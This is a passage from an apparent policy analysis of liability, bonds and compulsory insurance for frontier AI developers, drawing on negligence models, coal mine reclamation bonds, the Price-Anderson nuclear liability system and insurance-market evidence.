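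At the ideal level of care, another dollar of precaution prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. A company at that level will want to do less if:

**c × (1 − R) > A × q**

Here c is the cost of one more unit of care, R is the chance that a court would hold the company liable for an accident, A is the expected harm that remains, and q is how much one more unit of care reduces R. If the right-hand side is larger, the company will want to take more care than is ideal.

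Suppose each $1 million a developer spends on safety removes about 5% of the remaining expected harm. Once it has spent $100 million, $20 million of expected harm remains, so the next million would prevent about $1 million of harm. That makes $100 million the ideal amount. Suppose also that the developer considers every standard within a certain range equally likely and assumes no court will accept less than a legal minimum.

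| Standard the developer expects from courts | Legal minimum | What the developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| Between $95 million and $105 million | None | $105 million |
| Between $20 million and $180 million | None | $92 million |
| Between $80 million and $180 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| Between $100 million and $180 million | $100 million | $104 million |

In the second row, a developer that had spent $100 million would have a 50% chance of liability after an accident. Spending another $1 million would save it $500,000 by preventing harm and $125,000 by improving its chances in court, so the extra spending would not be worthwhile. The $80 million minimum raises the chance of liability for a developer that has spent $100 million to 80%. The extra $1 million then saves $800,000 by preventing harm and $200,000 in court, which exactly covers its cost, so the developer spends $100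 million although the rule requires only $80 million.

Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that the best minimum lies below the ideal level of care as long as liability remains a real threat. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later showed that the argument needs one further, mild assumption. A minimum does harm if companies are already too careful, as in the first row, and it works only if courts can still find a company negligent after it has complied. If legislators made compliance a complete defence, the developer in the example would spend only $80 million.

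Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty about the legal standard. The standard for frontier AI is similarly uncertain today, since courts have barely begun to consider how much testing a developer owes the public. The Kolstad model also implies that lawmakers can improve matters without working out the ideal level of care, by requiring precautions that are clearly worthwhile, such as basic protection against the theft of model weights.

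### Reclamation bonds for coal mines

A minimum rule does not ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes, and the model leaves out bankruptcy. American coal mining law addresses this problem directly. Under a 1977 law, a company needs a permit before it mines and must submit a plan for restoring the land. It must also provide a financial guarantee large enough for the regulator to finish the restoration if the company does not, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

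The regulator releases the bond in stages. A company can recover 60% once it has refilled and regraded the land, but to recover all of it, the company must also show that plants have grown back successfully for five years, or ten in dry areas. West Virginia, for example, requires at least 500 woody plants per acre, of at least five tree species, on land that will become forest. If the company fails to meet these requirements, the regulator does not have to prove that anyone was careless or wait for a court to value the damage.

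Regulators held about $10.2 billion in these guarantees in 2017. According to IEEFA, an energy research group, outside companies called sureties backed 76% of the total. They charge the mining company a fee and promise to pay if it defaults. Other mining companies provided collateral, such as cash or property. The remaining 12% or so was in "self-bonds", which were backed by the mining company's own finances. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* reported that companies liked self-bonds because they cost nothing.

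A self-bond fails when the regulator needs it, because a company that cannot restore its land usually cannot pay someone else to do it either. Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Alpha had self-bonds for about $411 million of restoration work in Wyoming, and in the bankruptcy the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Wyoming did not have to pay for the restoration because the mines kept running and their owners later obtained guarantees from sureties. GAO recommended that Congress ban self-bonds, and found that no other type of energy or mineral extraction it examined was allowed to use them.

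Ordinary bonds can fall short too. IEEFA reports that mining companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016, and that nearly a quarter of these did not cover the clean-up. The original estimate may, for example, have left out decades of treatment for polluted water. A surety can also run out of money if many mining companies fail at once.

Reclamation bonds work as well as they do because every mine damages land, engineers can estimate the cost of repair, and inspectors can see when the work is finished. A catastrophe caused by AI has none of these features. A regulator would not know how large a bond to require, or when it was safe to return the money for a model that anyone could still copy and run. Bonds would be better suited to AI duties with a known cost. For instance, a chatbot company could post a bond to pay for deleting children's conversations if it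 went bankrupt. In Character.AI's case, state attorneys general had to ask the bankruptcy court to keep sensitive data out of the sale.

### Nuclear liability under the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because a serious accident is unlikely but could cost more than the company responsible is worth. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to arrange cover and limited what they would owe. The table gives the current amounts for large reactors, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

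| Source of money | When the operators pay | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | Every year, in premiums | $500 million |
| All operators, about $158 million per reactor for 95 reactors | After an accident | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on all operators | If the other money may not be enough | About $750 million |
| Congress | It promises only to consider further relief | No fixed amount |

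The first three sources add up to about $16.3 billion. Insurance for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the $500 million it covers. Operators pay almost nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, so $15 billion doesn't have to sit idle.

Victims might have to wait for that money. Federal regulations (eCFR) limit payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year for each accident. At that rate, the operators would provide at most $2.3 billion a year and take seven years to pay the full amount. They must show in advance that they can pay, for example with a surety bond or government securities held in escrow. But they may also use a certified statement of their own cash flow, which resembles a coal company's self-bond. The regulator has stronger powers than Wyoming had, because it can pay on an operator's behalf, claim the operator's property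 and suspend its licence.

The system's largest test in the United States was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the last litigation did not end until 2003. The claims were much too small to reach the second layer, so nobody knows how well the operators would pay in a disaster.

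Under Price-Anderson, all large reactors share the second layer of coverage equally, according to CRS (2025), the research service of the US Congress. The operator that caused the accident therefore pays no more into that layer per reactor than its most careful competitor, which weakens its incentive to prevent accidents. But every operator also has more reason to worry about the others' safety, since it will have to help pay for their accidents.

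### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against harm above it. Compensation payments for the Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded ¥10 trillion (roughly $70 billion), over four times what the American system guarantees. After a similar accident in the United States, victims or taxpayers would bear most of the cost unless Congress found another way to make the industry pay.

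The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. If it would cause $100 billion in harm above the cap, the cap is worth $100,000 a year per reactor at a yearly chance of one in a million, and $10 million at one in 10,000. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the value at about $600,000 per reactor in 2008, but warned that any estimate was uncertain.

Supporters reply that operators pay for their own insurance and for the second layer, and that in return for the cap they must waive certain defences after a sufficiently serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. A victim may be better off with a reliable claim on $16 billion than with an unlimited claim on a bankrupt utility. That is a good argument for compulsory cover, but Congress could require the same cover without capping what a richer operator owes.

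### Putting $50 billion behind an AI developer

In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion in assets would not spend $400 million to remove a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, because its expected liability was only $100 million. If the law required it to secure $50 billion for victims in advance, its expected liability would rise to $500 million and the precaution would be worth its cost.

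The developer does not have $50 billion, so it would need someone else to guarantee $40 billion of it. Whether it still buys the precaution then depends on what the guarantor can check. An insurer that charges a fair premium and can check whether the developer has taken the precaution will charge $400 million without it and nothing with it. An insurer that cannot check will charge the same either way.

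| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it spend the $400 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No required cover | $100 million | No |
| $40 billion of insurance, with a premium that depends on the precaution | $500 million | Yes |
| $40 billion of insurance, with the same premium either way | $100 million | No |
| Insurance that also protects the developer's own $10 billion, with the same premium either way | $0 | No |

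The last row illustrates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) similarly found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken it otherwise. A law that required insurance without giving insurers a way to inspect developers could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even though it would leave more money for the victims.

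A shared layer like the one in nuclear power would instead give a developer's rivals a reason to prevent its accidents. Suppose four rivals each agreed to pay up to $10 billion after an accident caused by the developer. The developer could still lose only its own $10 billion, so its incentive would not change, but its carelessness would expose the rivals to a combined $400 million in expected losses. The five companies would gain $100 million overall if the developer bought the precaution. For that to happen, the rivals would have to be able to inspect its work and make it act.

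Nuclear operators did not use that opportunity for several years. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but the operators set up an effective body to regulate themselves only after Three Mile Island (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). AI companies would also have to share information about their most valuable systems with direct competitors, whereas utilities serving different regions rarely compete.

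### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers have sometimes made their customers much safer. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the regulator's findings.

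But insurance can also reduce liability without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help companies keep damaging evidence about their security from coming out, and some employment insurers have mainly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits. Trout argues that strict liability makes such tactics less attractive, because a company cannot escape payment by hiding evidence of carelessness.

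Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that insurers are most likely to improve safety when they cover large losses for a few big customers. Inspecting each customer is then worth the expense, and one disaster could ruin the insurer. Research on pollution insurance supports this conclusion. Such insurance appears to reduce large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has sometimes made frequent, small-scale pollution worse.

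Specialised insurers also tend to do better than general ones, especially customer-owned insurers called *mutuals*. A mutual's members benefit directly from preventing losses, and they often know one another's work well. An insurer that dominates its market has more reason to pay for safety research, since competitors cannot use the results to take its customers.

Trout applies these findings to two possible laws for AI.

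| | Weaker design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many AI developers and businesses that use their systems | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Specified catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | A financially strong outside insurer or a mutual |

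The rule about subsidiaries matters because large companies often insure themselves through one, known as a captive. A captive moves money within the group and has little reason to challenge its parent, so it has much the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond. Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, to require insurers to create a joint pool.

Insurance cover of $2 billion would barely change the earlier calculation. It would raise the amount available from the $10 billion developer to $12 billion, and the expected cost of a disaster from $100 million to $120 million. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's conditions, such as requiring the developer to improve its security before it could get cover.

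That fits Trout's view that a shortage of assets is not the main reason large AI companies take too little care. Alphabet or Microsoft could already pay $20 billion. Trout sees more danger in the race for market share and in overconfident founders, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. An outside insurer with the power to refuse cover might restrain them more than a cash requirement would. But an insurer with only $2 billion at stake might accept a small chance of losing it in return for high premiums.

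### What insurers cover and exclude

Tran notes that insurers have started to sell cover for some AI failures, including losses from chatbots that invent facts. Ordinary business policies that do not mention AI may also cover such losses, because American courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, which leaves room for disputes over claims.

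Many insurers are now removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites data showing 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement coverage from admitted insurers, which state regulators license and supervise most closely. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, said that insurers were adding AI exclusions faster than AI coverage and that most businesses had not bought separate AI insurance (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

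These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they suggest that developers may also struggle to get cover for a catastrophe, since insurers are already excluding far smaller risks. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave several of the worst AI scenarios uninsured. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which would pay for at most 0.3% of the $100 billion disaster in the example.

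A law could create demand for much larger policies, but it could not ensure that insurers sell them. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few would offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Above about $500 million, the market would probably fail. Even if insurers offered $40 billion of cover at 6%, it would cost $2.4 billion a year, six times the fair premium in the example.

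### Pricing a risk with no loss history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there have been no catastrophic AI claims. They had the same problem with nuclear power, yet they judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor. An official 1975 study had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, the regulator reviewed what had actually happened and found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

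The insurers knew what kind of accident they were trying to price. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Insurers might therefore make a rough estimate for an AI-assisted cyberattack but miss a type of disaster nobody had imagined.

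Insurance can still be useful when it is only roughly priced. An insurer could charge more for a model with more users or access to more critical systems, even if it could not tell which developer had the better safeguards. The higher premiums would discourage developers from releasing risky systems too widely, but would give them little reason to make each system safer. The insurer could partly solve this problem by requiring specific protections, as cyber insurers do when they require two-step login.

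### The burden on smaller companies

Compulsory cover can also shut out companies whose work is worth the risk. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in assets expects to earn $50 million from a system with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so society gains $40 million on average if the start-up goes ahead. A rule requiring it to hold $10 billion would stop it. Insurance at the fair price of about $10 million would let it go ahead, but a premium of 6% of the amount covered would cost $600 million and stop it too.

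Shavell identifies this as a disadvantage of requiring companies to hold assets or insurance. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that a complete ban on companies that cannot pay can be best if care affects the size of an accident rather than its likelihood. An AI developer's precautions may affect both. Testing a model before release might prevent an accident, while a way to shut it down quickly might limit the damage.

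Lawmakers could reduce the burden of compulsory insurance by requiring it only for the most capable models or by raising the required cover as use of a model grows. California's SB 53 uses revenue as one of its tests, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a small company that releases a powerful model for anyone to download could cause as much harm as a large one.

### Tying up money, and disasters beyond any bond

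A cash bond avoids relying on insurers, but it can cost more than the harm it prevents. If investors expect a 10% return and the bond earns 4% in safe government debt, a $50 billion deposit costs the developer $3 billion a year. In the example, the bond would lead the developer to take a precaution that makes society $600 million better off. Even if the 1% risk recurred every year, the bond would cost five times as much as society gained from it. A promise to pay after an accident, like the second layer in nuclear power, costs far less but gives companies a chance to resist paying when the money is due.

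No private arrangement can cover the largest disasters. Trout estimates that even the biggest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of liability cover in total. Adding that cover to the developer's own $10 billion would raise its expected liability to $300 million, still too little to make it buy the $400 million precaution. If the possible harm were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the expected harm would be ten times larger, but the developer's expected liability would not change.

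A government could agree to pay for losses above what insurers can cover and charge developers for the risk. Developers would then pay something even for risks, such as human extinction, that would otherwise cost them nothing. But the government would have to estimate the odds of such losses, and developers would lobby for a low price. If it charged too little, it would be subsidizing them, as critics say governments do with nuclear power. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to support private AI risks at all, since AI may not provide a clear public benefit as vaccines do.

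Lawmakers therefore have to rely more on minimum safety rules as the possible disaster grows. Kolstad and colleagues find that the minimum should fall below the ideal level of care only when liability can induce a company to take the remaining care. If no court could make the company pay, the rule should require the ideal level. For ordinary AI accidents, lawmakers can set a modest minimum and rely on the threat of damages to prompt further care. For catastrophes, where the evidence is weakest, they would have to decide how much care is enough.
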